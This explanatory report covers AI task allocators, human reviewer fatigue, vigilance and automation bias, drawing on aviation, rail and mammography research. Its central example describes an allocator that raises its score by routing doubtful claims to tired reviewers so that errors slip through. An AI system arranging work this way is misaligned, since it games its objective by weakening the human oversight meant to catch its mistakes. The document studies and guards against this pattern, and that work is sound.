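# AI task allocation that exploits human fatigue, attention limits and deference

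## Task allocation and the human limits it can use

When an organisation divides work between people and AI systems, an allocator is the system that decides who does a task, in what order and at what pace. It may be a model trained on years of records or a few rules in a spreadsheet. Some allocators take account of how people tire, lose attention or come to trust a machine. This information can be used to protect people from overload, but it can also be used against them. Every allocator has an allocation objective, the score that its builders designed or tuned it to maximise. If that score rises when a tired or trusting person misses an error, the allocator can increase it by arranging work so that people miss errors. There is little evidence that allocators in everyday use have learned to do this, but the mechanism is simple and requires nothing unusual.

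### A reviewer and a day's queue

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to settle small claims. The system reads each claim and proposes to pay or refuse it, making 1,000 proposals on an ordinary day. The insurer also employs a few reviewers, people who check, approve or correct the AI system's output. Each can get through about 150 claims a day.

The allocator may control four things. It may decide whether the machine handles a claim alone or with a person, and which person. (In one method, called "learning to defer," engineers train a system to choose, case by case, between its own answer and a human's.) It may choose which claims make up a reviewer's 150, whether those for the largest sums, those where the AI system's confidence is lowest, or a random sample. It may also set the order, so that the hard claims arrive at nine in the morning or at five in the afternoon. And it may set the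 pace, meaning how soon the next claim appears and how long a session runs before a break.

All four affect how many errors a reviewer finds. If 20 of her 150 proposals are wrong and she stops 15, her catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that a reviewer stops, is 75 per cent. She might stop 12 or 18 if the same claims came in a different order or at a faster pace. The insurer's ordinary records will not show the difference, because nobody knows about the errors she let through. To measure her catch rate, the insurer would have to add seeded errors, which are known and harmless mistakes, to the queue.

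### Fatigue, attention, workload and trust

A lapse is a failure to notice or act that the same person would probably have avoided if rested, attentive and independent. For example, a reviewer lapses if she knows the signs of a forged medical bill but misses them at the end of a long day. Many mistakes are not lapses, such as approving the bill because nobody taught her what a real one looks like.

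Several conditions make lapses more likely, and people tend to call them all "being tired". Fatigue is a state of the body, which ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines as a reduced capability for mental or physical performance caused by lost sleep, long hours awake, the phase of the body clock, or workload. A nurse who misses her exit while driving home after a night shift is fatigued. The UK Civil Aviation Authority applies the same definition to anyone with safety-related duties and notes that managers are as susceptible as pilots.

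The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. Even a well-rested lifeguard at a quiet pool will notice less in the fortieth minute than in the fifth. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) drew on wartime-era vigilance research to put the limit of effective attention at about half an hour, even for highly motivated people, when they watch a source on which very little happens. A claims reviewer acts on every case, so the half-hour figure does not directly apply to her. But if one claim in a hundred is wrong, she is also looking for a rare signal.

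Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person relative to what that person can handle. A cook who can easily manage two orders at once is overloaded with nine. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* says that workload rises when demands increase or capacity drops, and that fatigue is one of the things that lower capacity. The same queue of tasks is therefore a heavier workload at 5 p.m. than at 9 a.m. ICAO lists workload among the causes of fatigue, so each can increase the other. Too little workload also does harm, by causing boredom.

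The remaining terms concern trust. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works, as when a driver stops glancing over her shoulder because the blind-spot light has never been wrong. Automation bias means following an automated suggestion in place of one's own search or judgement, as when a driver sees a "road closed" sign but follows the satnav past it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both. It links complacency to situations where other tasks compete for the person's attention, and finds that experts are subject to both complacency and bias. Simple practice does not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

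Deference is accepting an AI system's output without an independent check. Someone who clicks "accept all" on a page of spelling corrections is deferring. Complacency or bias produces this behaviour, but only the behaviour shows up in a log. Deference to a correct output does no immediate harm, so people drift into it. A high approval rate proves little by itself, because a reviewer who approves 98 per cent of claims may be deferring or may be checking a system that is right 98 per cent of the time.

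Designers of an allocator need to distinguish between these limits because they have different remedies. Sleep helps with fatigue, and a change of task may help with the vigilance decrement. Neither gives a reviewer a reason to doubt a system that has been right 400 times in a row, so she can be rested and unhurried but still complacent.

### From Fitts's lists to adaptive automation

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report for the US National Research Council on the future of air traffic control. It included two lists, which engineers still cite, of what people and machines each do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints all 11 statements. Six name things that people then did better: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling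 the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. The other five name things that machines did better: responding quickly and forcefully, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and computing, and doing many things at once. A designer who followed the lists literally would give each function to whichever side does it better.

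Each decision the claims reviewer makes calls for judgement, which is on the human list, but making 150 of them in a row is repetitive routine work, which is on the machine list. The lists can't account for this because they compare a typical person with a typical machine, once, at the design stage. De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that the lists leave out fatigue, stress, motivation and change over time, but defend them as a good first approximation of what designers end up automating. Fitts himself called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

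The text around the lists has aged better. Fitts and his co-authors urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down. They wanted people to have active tasks to keep them alert. They also observed that researchers can seldom work with a system's real goals, such as safety, and have to use more immediate measures as proxies. The objective used to allocate tasks is almost always a proxy of this kind.

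Bainbridge developed the warning about monitoring into a full argument. Designers often regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, chiefly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. People cannot keep watching for rare failures, and taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises because the system does the work. The company also asks the operator to judge whether the computer is doing the job well, even though it installed the computer because the computer does the job better. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, interpret her "irony" as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

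Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's studies of process plants and flight decks and reports no experiment of its own, but several of its details closely fit a review queue. Plant managers tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a written log, and Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can likewise click "approve" without noticing what they are approving. She also considered artificially increasing the number of signals to keep operators awake, but thought it a mistake to do so by making the computer fail more often, since operators would stop trusting it. The same objection applies to planting errors in a review queue. She also argued that if a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them at a rate the person can follow, even when that is technically inefficient.

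One response was adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and machine during the work, according to the situation or the person's state, instead of fixing the division of labour in advance. The engineer William Rouse proposed it in 1976. An early version, which Bainbridge describes, used only the number of tasks waiting. The computer took over decisions once the operator had one other task waiting while controlling by hand, or three with the autopilot on. In *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) said the aim was to keep a pilot's workload neither too low nor too high. A system could shift tasks in response to events in the mission, measurements of the pilot, or a model's predictions of the pilot's performance. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that most design advice at the time was "armchair" analysis.

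Letting people do the switching themselves, an arrangement called adaptable automation, gives an overtaxed pilot one more thing to do, as Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a US Army review. A bigger problem appears in a 1972 observation that Bainbridge quotes, in which people let the computer assign tasks when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. This strengthens the case for automatic switching, provided the automatic estimate is reasonably accurate.

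The evidence has improved since 1992. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, cite experiments in which adaptive automation at least partly relieved unbalanced workload, complacency and operators' losing track of what the system is doing. Practice lags behind, and Vogl and colleagues note that pilots of current aircraft often still have to select the automation by hand. Outside aviation, Ali, Tilbury and Robert (2022), in *Considerations for Task Allocation in Human-Robot Teams*, describe allocation methods that minimise operators' mental load and one that tracks fatigue as it changes. They also raise a concern mostly missing from the older literature, that people may overtrust the allocator itself and follow its assignments when they should not.

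### Accommodating a limit and exploiting a lapse

The adaptive tradition assumes that whoever estimates a person's state will use the estimate to help. Nothing in the estimate guarantees that.

Suppose two insurers have identical records showing that a reviewer's catch rate drops after three in the afternoon. The first scores its allocator on how many wrong proposals are stopped, so the allocator sends her the doubtful claims in the morning and other work from three. The second scores its allocator on claims closed per day. An approval takes her 30 seconds, but a correction takes ten minutes because she has to write to the claimant. Doubtful claims are the most likely to need correcting, so the second allocator closes more claims by saving the doubtful ones for late afternoon, when she is more likely to approve them.

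The first insurer accommodates a human limit by allocating work so that the limit does less harm, while the second exploits a lapse by allocating work so that the allocator scores higher because the lapse occurs. Both insurers know the same things about the same woman, so their knowledge doesn't distinguish them. The timetable alone wouldn't either, because an insurer might have an innocent reason to put hard claims late in the day, such as documents that only arrive at noon.

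A thought experiment, the replacement test, separates the two. A person who does not lapse replaces the reviewer, and everything else stays fixed: the claims, the AI system's proposals, the order, the pace and the scoring rule. The test is whether the allocator's score falls. At the first insurer, the score rises or stays the same, because the new reviewer stops at least as many errors. At the second, she finds errors that her predecessor approved, and each one takes ten minutes, so fewer claims close by evening and the score falls, which shows that part of the original score came from the lapses.

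The replacement has to match the original reviewer in training, authority and typing speed, or the test will measure those differences instead. If the replacement takes longer only because she reads the file, the extra time belongs in the comparison, because the original reviewer saved that time by not reading it.

Almost any measure of output will fall when people take more care, so the test will to some extent flag every organisation that counts finished work. The size of the fall matters, which is a reason to put the test into numbers. A slight fall may be acceptable for the sake of a simple measure, but it still shows the builder which way further tuning will push. An allocation can also pass the test and still be bad. An allocator whose score ignores errors altogether does not score higher by exhausting a reviewer, but through neglect it could exhaust them just as much as one that does.

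The result of the replacement test does not depend on what anyone intended or on whether the allocator learned anything. Imagine that the second insurer's allocator has no machine learning, only an operations manager who sets the session length, the seconds between claims and the order of the queue. Each month she changes one setting and keeps the change if more claims close. She has never seen a catch rate and wishes the reviewers well. She keeps longer sessions, shorter gaps between claims, and a queue that puts doubtful claims at the end of the day, when they seem to go through more smoothly, though she doesn't know why. After a year her rule may look much like the one a learning system would have produced, and the test gives the same result for both.

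## Measuring fatigue, attention and workload

Both insurers in the example knew that the reviewer's catch rate drops after 3 p.m. A real insurer would struggle to find that out, because wrong proposals are rare, nobody records the ones she lets through, and she may do worse in the afternoon only because the hard files arrive at 2 p.m. So builders usually estimate how well she is checking from something easier to observe, such as how long she has been working or how much she slept.

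| Signal | What it helps predict | How it goes wrong | What it asks of the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases done | Effort since the last break | Easy and hard cases count the same | Nothing; the software already logs it |
| Time on task | The vigilance decrement | The decrement varies by task and may be absent | Nothing extra |
| Sleep history | Fatigue over a shift or a roster | A roster shows when she could sleep, not whether she did | Nothing for a roster; a diary or wristband reaches into her home |
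| Reaction test | Alertness at that moment | It measures speed, not judgement | Several minutes away from work each time |
| Self-report scale | How demanding the work feels | One rating blurs a whole session, and people may shade answers their employer will read | A form, or an interruption |
| Eye, heart and voice sensors | Workload now and a few minutes ahead | Sensors fail, and exercise or bright light shifts the same readings | Wearing equipment under constant monitoring |

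None of these signals shows whether she trusts the machine too much, which takes separate measurement.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more submarines the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face, one step a second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps, and the watcher had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

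The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a two-hour test in which people watched a clock for signals. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly. A half-hour break restored it completely. In another version, people expected a telephone call during the test. Waiting for it made them perform worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when the call came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Telling people that an aircraft was about to enter a danger zone, and that they should expect more signals, had no effect on performance.

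Hundreds of later experiments found the same decline, usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. The decline is steeper when events come quickly, and signals are easier to miss when they are faint, brief or irregular. Complexity can increase or reduce the decline. The National Academies' chapter reports that people who watched three displays at once began missing signals from the start, but that in other experiments people watched between six and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline. They still missed many signals throughout.

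A fall in detections can also mean two different things. The watcher may have become worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, or she may want more evidence before she reports one. Signal detection theory separates the two with a hit rate H, the share of real signals she reports, and a false-alarm rate F, the share of non-signals she reports:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

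Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If the claims reviewer stops 75 per cent of wrong proposals in the morning and queries 5 per cent of right ones, her d′ is 2.3 and her c is 0.5. If by late afternoon she stops 60 per cent of wrong proposals and queries 2 per cent of right ones, her d′ is still 2.3 but her c has risen to 0.9. She can tell right proposals from wrong ones as well as she could in the morning, but she has become more reluctant to query them. If she instead stops 60 per cent and still queries 5 per cent, her d′ has dropped to 1.9. Her catch rate is the same in both cases, but making queries less laborious may be enough in the first, while in the second she probably needs a rest or other work.

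Researchers have argued since the 1960s about which of these explains the decrement. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of experiments, reviewers in the 1970s mostly blamed a stricter criterion. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues then found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, with an average effect size of 0.73. The 2025 review questions that result, partly because false alarms in these experiments are so rare that d′ is hard to estimate, and partly because people on a long watch may stop looking for a while.

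### The CO-OPS trial in breast screening

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories, where a missed signal endangers no one. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database and only four from real work. Some of these researchers had already run a very large trial called CO-OPS.

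In England, two readers independently examine each woman's mammograms, normally working through a batch in the same order. If attention fades during a batch, both readers are least attentive when examining the same women's mammograms. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether it would help to have the two readers go through the batch in opposite orders. The trial changed only the order, which is one of the four things an allocator may control.

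It covered 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres. Software randomly assigned each of 37,688 batches, typically of about 35 women, to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. Three years of routine records from eight centres had suggested that reading in opposite orders might find one extra cancer for every 2,000 women, and the researchers made the trial large enough to detect a gain of that size.

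They found no gain. Readers working in opposite orders detected cancer in 0.88 per cent of women (5,272 cases), compared with 0.87 per cent (5,212) for readers working in the same order. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which excludes the 0.05-point gain they had hoped for. Readers disagreed with each other about equally often in both groups.

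A further analysis suggests why. A single reader was as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case as in the first, but raised fewer false alarms. The recall rate, the share of women a reader wanted to call back for more tests, fell from 6.4 to 4.6 per cent over 40 cases.

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for a decrement to show. The 2024 study therefore used the same data to follow readers through as many as 200 cases without a 20-minute break, which took most of them more than two hours. It also counted cancers found within three years of the screening. The share of cancers detected stayed flat, the recall rate fell from 4.66 to 3.24 per cent, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, however, found a small drop in detected cancers, about 0.2 per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases, and a much larger drop in false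 alarms.

These results count against an allocator that assumes a fatigue curve. The routine records had suggested a benefit that disappeared under randomisation, so a system trained on such records could easily learn a pattern that does not exist. A system that tracked only how often readers intervene would have made a worse mistake, because it would have treated the falling recall rate as a sign of fatigue and sent in a fresh reader, who would have recalled more healthy women and found no more cancers. Simulation results for FALCON, an allocation method discussed under "Building an allocation rule that accounts for fatigue", do not settle the matter either, since they apply to real reviewers only as far as its simulated fatigue curve does.

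Reviewers can still tire. Mammogram readers have some protection because they set their own pace, choose their own breaks, and can see the image until they decide, whereas a skip on Mackworth's clock was gone in a second. An allocator that controls the pace removes some of that protection. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners whose performance declined over time only when bags came quickly.

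The trial also did not record how many hours the readers had worked, and long shifts look worse than long batches. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. Major discrepancies between their first reading and the final one occurred in 2 per cent of reports from the last two hours of a shift, compared with 1 per cent of earlier reports. A second study in the review, of nearly three million examinations, linked both longer shifts and heavier volumes to more major discrepancies. Neither study was randomised, so harder cases arriving late could explain part of the difference. Still, an allocator should probably treat minutes since a break and hours into the shift as separate inputs.

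### Sleep, rosters and the 20 per cent rule

Transport companies use biomathematical models to predict fatigue over hours and days rather than minutes. Such a model is a set of equations that uses an air or rail crew's work times, and sleep times if known, to estimate how much sleep each person has lost, how long they have been awake and what phase their body clock is in. The model then uses these estimates to predict the level of fatigue at each point in a shift. Raslear, Gertler and DiFiore (2013), in *Work schedules, sleep, fatigue, and accidents in the US railroad industry*, ran schedules and sleep patterns from five surveys of rail workers through one such model, the Fatigue Avoidance Scheduling Tool (FAST).

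US regulators have written score thresholds for such models into law. The rule for commuter and intercity passenger trains, *Analysis of work schedules* in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), accepts FAST and a second model, Fatigue Audit InterDyne (FAID). FAST scores go down as fatigue rises, while FAID scores go up. As of July 2026, a schedule crosses the fatigue threshold if the FAST score is 70 or lower, or the FAID score 72 or higher, for at least 20 per cent of the time worked in a duty tour. The railroad must then reduce the risk under a plan approved by the Federal Railroad Administration, or show that it needs the schedule and cannot reduce the risk enough. It must also consult the affected employees, and the agency audits schedules every two years.

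A threshold of this kind gives schedulers an incentive to plan up to it. If a driver's FAST score is 69 for an hour and fifty minutes of a ten-hour duty, the schedule passes, because that is less than 20 per cent of the duty. A schedule that kept her score at 90 or above would also pass, and software told to minimise crew costs within the rule will choose whichever is cheaper. Over thousands of rosters, it will tend to push people towards the limit wherever that saves money. This is an inference from the form of the rule, not evidence that any railroad schedules this way, but anyone who builds the rule into an allocator as a hard constraint should expect the same result.

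The thresholds are also less precise than they look. Philbrick (2017), in *Modelling the effectiveness of fatigue countermeasures in rail operations*, explains that analysts equated FAID's cutoff with FAST's by running 101 typical passenger-rail schedules through both models. The scores were strongly related, which suggests that the models measure similar things. But this comparison didn't check either model against accidents, and only about three of the schedules started at midnight, where a fatigue model matters most. The effect of fatigue also depends on the type of work. According to a historical account from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, the psychologist Robert Wilkinson found that losing a single night's sleep harmed performance on long, dull tests, but that the effect disappeared when the task was complex or arousing. The same fatigue score may therefore indicate a larger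 drop in performance for a reviewer with a monotonous queue than for one with varied, difficult files.

A reaction test measures the person rather than her roster. In the most common one, the psychomotor vigilance task, she repeatedly presses a button as soon as a timer starts running, usually for ten minutes or less. Researchers count responses slower than half a second as "lapses", a much narrower meaning than a missed error in someone's work. *The vigilance decrement* reports that people barely improve at the test with practice and that even a three-minute version picks up sleep loss. Reaction speed may also track detection. In a 1958 experiment, people who watched a Mackworth-style clock while pressing a button at flashes of light noticed most on the clock when they were quickest with the button. But watching a clock is very different from judging whether a medical bill is genuine. Testing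 also takes time, and a company that tests its reviewers every hour loses at least three minutes of each reviewer's work per test.

### Estimating workload in human-robot teams

Robotics researchers have gone furthest in using such estimates to allocate work. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes an assembly system in which the robot takes over tasks when the worker's estimated fatigue passes a safe limit and hands them back once the worker has recovered.

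In *SAHRTA*, Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020) did something similar for mental work. Eighteen people supervised a simulated remotely piloted aircraft while doing four jobs at once: keeping a circle on cross-hairs with a joystick, resetting lights and gauges, balancing fuel tanks, and answering radio calls. Each job had its own screen, and people had to walk between them. The workload changed every seven and a half minutes between too little, normal and too much. People had to reset one light or gauge a minute when the workload was too low, and twenty a minute when it was too high.

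The system worked in three steps:

1. A chest strap and a microphone recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Every five seconds, neural networks turned the last 30 seconds of readings into estimates of several kinds of workload, and the system combined these into an overall score.
2. Another network used the last three estimates to predict the person's performance one minute ahead, on a scale from 0 to 1.
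3. If predicted performance fell below 0.70, or three estimates in a row showed overload, the system automated every job the person was not working on at that moment. It handed the jobs back when predicted performance rose above 0.85 or three estimates in a row showed too little load.

The gap between 0.70 and 0.85, and the wait for three estimates, keep the system from switching back and forth, which would add to the workload. The system could also change how it communicated, for example by letting people answer radio calls by voice instead of walking over to a mouse.

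Ten people worked without the system, and eight each worked with two versions of it. In the heavy periods, average performance was 0.56 without the system and between 0.66 and 0.77 with it, depending on the version. Heard and colleagues warn that most of these comparisons are hard to interpret, because the score averages whichever jobs were active at the time. The fairest comparison is with the version that automated nothing and changed only the communication, which scored 0.72. But the system had no real speech recognition. When it detected speech, it assumed the person had named the right radio and frequency, so wrong answers counted as right. Some of the gain on radio calls may therefore come from uncounted errors.

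The study also shows the weakness of rating workload only once, at the end of a session. NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, is a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, time pressure, frustration and three other aspects of a task. The average score after the session was almost the same with the system (60.2) as without it (60.0). In quick ratings during the session, however, participants reported clearly less load in the heavy periods with the system (15.2 against 18.7, on a scale from 6 to 30). With 18 participants, the null result on NASA-TLX proves little, but a single rating of nearly an hour of alternating boredom and overload was likely to hide the difference.

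By the time an estimate shows overload, performance may already have dropped. Giolando and Adams (2025), in *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, therefore tried to predict workload one, two and four minutes ahead. They used data from 64 people aged 18 to 60 doing a similar exercise, and added an eye tracker and motion trackers. Their models predicted workload better than assuming it would stay the same, and with four minutes of past data they generally reached a rank correlation above 0.5, which Giolando and Adams count as acceptable. However, the "true" workload values came from a model of how demanding each task should be. The results therefore show that sensors can partly recover the difficulty the experimenters had scheduled, but not whether they can detect when someone is about to miss something, which is more important for an allocator. *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation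 for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (2023) also warns that if a sensor is faulty, the whole system acts on a wrong reading.

### One curve for everyone, or one for each person

The builder of a task-allocation system can fit one performance curve to a whole group or a separate curve to each person, and people differ enough to make separate curves attractive. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (2012), Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues studied seven readers in one centre whose recall rates ranged from 3.6 to 5.9 per cent. That range is wider than the average fall in recall rate over 40 cases in the CO-OPS trial.

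An individual curve is hard to estimate because it needs so much data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in catch rate from 75 per cent in the morning to 65 per cent in the afternoon, an insurer would need about 330 known errors in each half of the day. At two per half-day, that would take one reviewer 165 working days, and her habits or the AI system may have changed by then.

A common compromise starts from the group and moves towards the individual as evidence comes in:

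estimate = (n × own rate + k × group rate) / (n + k)

n is the number of known errors she has faced, and k is the number of observations the group's rate counts for. If the group catches 70 per cent of errors in the afternoon, k is 40, and a new reviewer catches 10 of her first 20, her estimate is 63 per cent rather than her raw rate of 50. If she is still catching half after 200 errors, her estimate is 53 per cent. Ali and colleagues follow the same principle in their work on robots, representing an unfamiliar teammate's abilities as a range of possibilities that narrows with each task outcome.

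Models based on group averages and models of individual workers both make mistakes, but about different people. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes an assembly line that allots rest by age, bodyweight and gender. Such a rule can be right on average and still give a fit 60-year-old breaks she doesn't need and a 30-year-old with a newborn too few. Individual models do worst for new and part-time staff, who have the least data, and for anyone unlike the people on whom researchers developed the sensors. *A Vision Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues* (2026), which estimates workload from camera images, tested its method on ten university volunteers with an average age of 21.6. A system that relies on heart rate could also mistake a worker whose medication slows her heart for one who is relaxed. More sensors might reduce some of these errors,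 but they would also increase surveillance, which the law limits (see "Legal duties on those who allocate work by AI").

Underestimating and overestimating fatigue cause different harms. If the allocator underestimates how tired a reviewer is, she gets hard claims when she can't handle them, and the misses go on her record. If it overestimates, she loses the hard claims and perhaps the pay or promotion that comes with them. Overestimates are also harder to discover. Once the allocator stops sending her hard claims in the afternoon, it collects no evidence of how well she would have handled them, so the estimate stays wrong unless someone sends her a few anyway.

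## Measuring deference and failure to check

A well-rested reviewer with a light workload may still approve every claim unread, and no wristband or reaction test will detect it. The insurer already has her approval rate, which is how often she agrees with the AI system, but this is very weak evidence of whether she checks the claims.

Let e be the share of the AI system's proposals that are wrong, c her catch rate, and f the share of right proposals that she rejects by mistake. Then:

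approval rate = 1 − e·c − (1 − e)·f

If 2 per cent of proposals are wrong, a reviewer who checks perfectly approves 98 per cent of them, and one who checks nothing approves 100 per cent. A reviewer who rejects 2 per cent at random to look diligent, without reading any, also approves 98 per cent but catches only 2 per cent of the errors. A rise in approvals over time from 98 to 99 per cent could mean that the AI system is making half as many errors or that the reviewer is missing half of them.

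To find c, the insurer has to know which proposals were wrong. It can plant some wrong ones (see "Testing an allocator before and after release"), have a second person re-examine a random sample of approved claims, or wait for later evidence, as the breast-screening researchers did when they counted cancers found within three years.

A low catch rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is deferring to the machine, because some errors are hard enough that she would have missed them on her own. The harm done by deference is the difference between how many errors she catches alone and how many she catches when she can see the machine's answer. Another way to measure it is to record her own answer before showing her the machine's, then count how often she switches to a wrong one.

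### Steady automation and a second task

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that the routine missed. Depending on the condition, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed low, stayed high, or alternated between the two every ten minutes.

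After about 20 minutes, people noticed far fewer of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, they noticed failures very efficiently whether or not reliability was constant. So complacency appeared when people monitored a routine whose reliability was constant while doing other work that needed attention.

An allocator can create both conditions. It may give a reviewer a second task to fill the gaps between claims, and it may send her only the kinds of claim for which the AI system's accuracy is constant. Each choice looks efficient, and neither affects how tired she is.

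### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested deference among people with years of training. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, and showed them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

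| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these images right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. It was also wrong in 30 per cent of the later cases, and a clinic would probably have stopped using such a tool. The experiment could therefore understate deference, since radiologists have less reason to doubt a system that is rarely wrong. A more serious limitation is that the figures compare reading with right and wrong suggestions, not reading with and without help. Correct suggestions may have raised the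 scores in the first column, so the harm from wrong suggestions may be smaller than the gap between the columns.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing comparison with unaided reading. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the product had failed to mark. The median reader found 71 per cent of these cancers unaided and 39 per cent with the product. Readers missed about three in ten of them unaided, and the absence of a mark seems to have led them to miss roughly another three in ten.

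When the product made the opposite error and wrongly marked 14 healthy cases as suspicious, however, readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of them with its help and only 21 per cent without. A false mark gave them a specific spot to examine and dismiss, which a missing mark did not. If insurance reviewers behave in the same way, wrong proposals that raise no flag will be the most dangerous.

The unaided round always came first, so the design cannot fully separate the product's influence from the effect of a second reading. Researchers also chose a difficult set of cases, and the product had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in it, so the drop on those 14 cannot show whether the product helps or harms screening overall. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Pesapane cites a study published a week later in which AI raised general radiologists'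 detection rate towards that of specialists. Deferring to a system that is usually right can improve the average result while making people less likely to catch the system's remaining errors.

Other studies found weaker effects. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a Milan experiment in which researchers shifted 30 per cent of an AI system's ratings by one category without telling the six radiologists. The radiologists followed the altered advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that a false AI finding cut the number of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 19 of 30 to 7 of 30, while the number for very experienced readers stayed at 19.

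People also defer to each other. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision if that reading came from an AI system rather than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8 against 85.0 per cent), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. An insurer that finds its reviewers deferring to an AI system should therefore check whether they also defer to colleagues before concluding that the AI is the cause.

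### Signs that someone is checking

Planted errors accumulate slowly, so builders look for signs of checking in ordinary work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list several warning signs. Review time may fall while the approval rate stays the same, or it may not rise when the work gets more complex. The reviewer may disagree less and less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes go up.

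*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested signs of this kind against known errors. In the study, 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes code by itself. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent.

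| Measure | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the finished code, round 1 (out of 5) | 4.30 | 4.12 |
| Confidence in the finished code, round 2 (out of 5) | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Self-rated thoroughness (out of 5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of that time without typing | 62% | 43% |

Confidence ratings were almost useless for detecting failure. In 34 of the 43 failures with a usable rating, the participant gave a confidence of 4 or 5. Self-rated thoroughness helped only when Dissanayake and colleagues compared ratings from the same person, because people use the scale differently. Heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not distinguish success from failure, and eye movements did so unreliably. Taib and colleagues also recorded only a small change in gaze when readers missed more cancers, from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations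 a second. It is hard to believe that this alone explains the fall in detection from 71 to 39 per cent, so camera footage of a reviewer looking at a file is weak evidence that the reviewer is checking it properly.

Time on the task looks much better, but part of that gap arises because people who find a defect then spend time fixing it. The figure for typing is a reason for caution about counting clicks and keystrokes as engagement, because people who fixed the defects spent more of their time apparently doing nothing, when they may have been reading.

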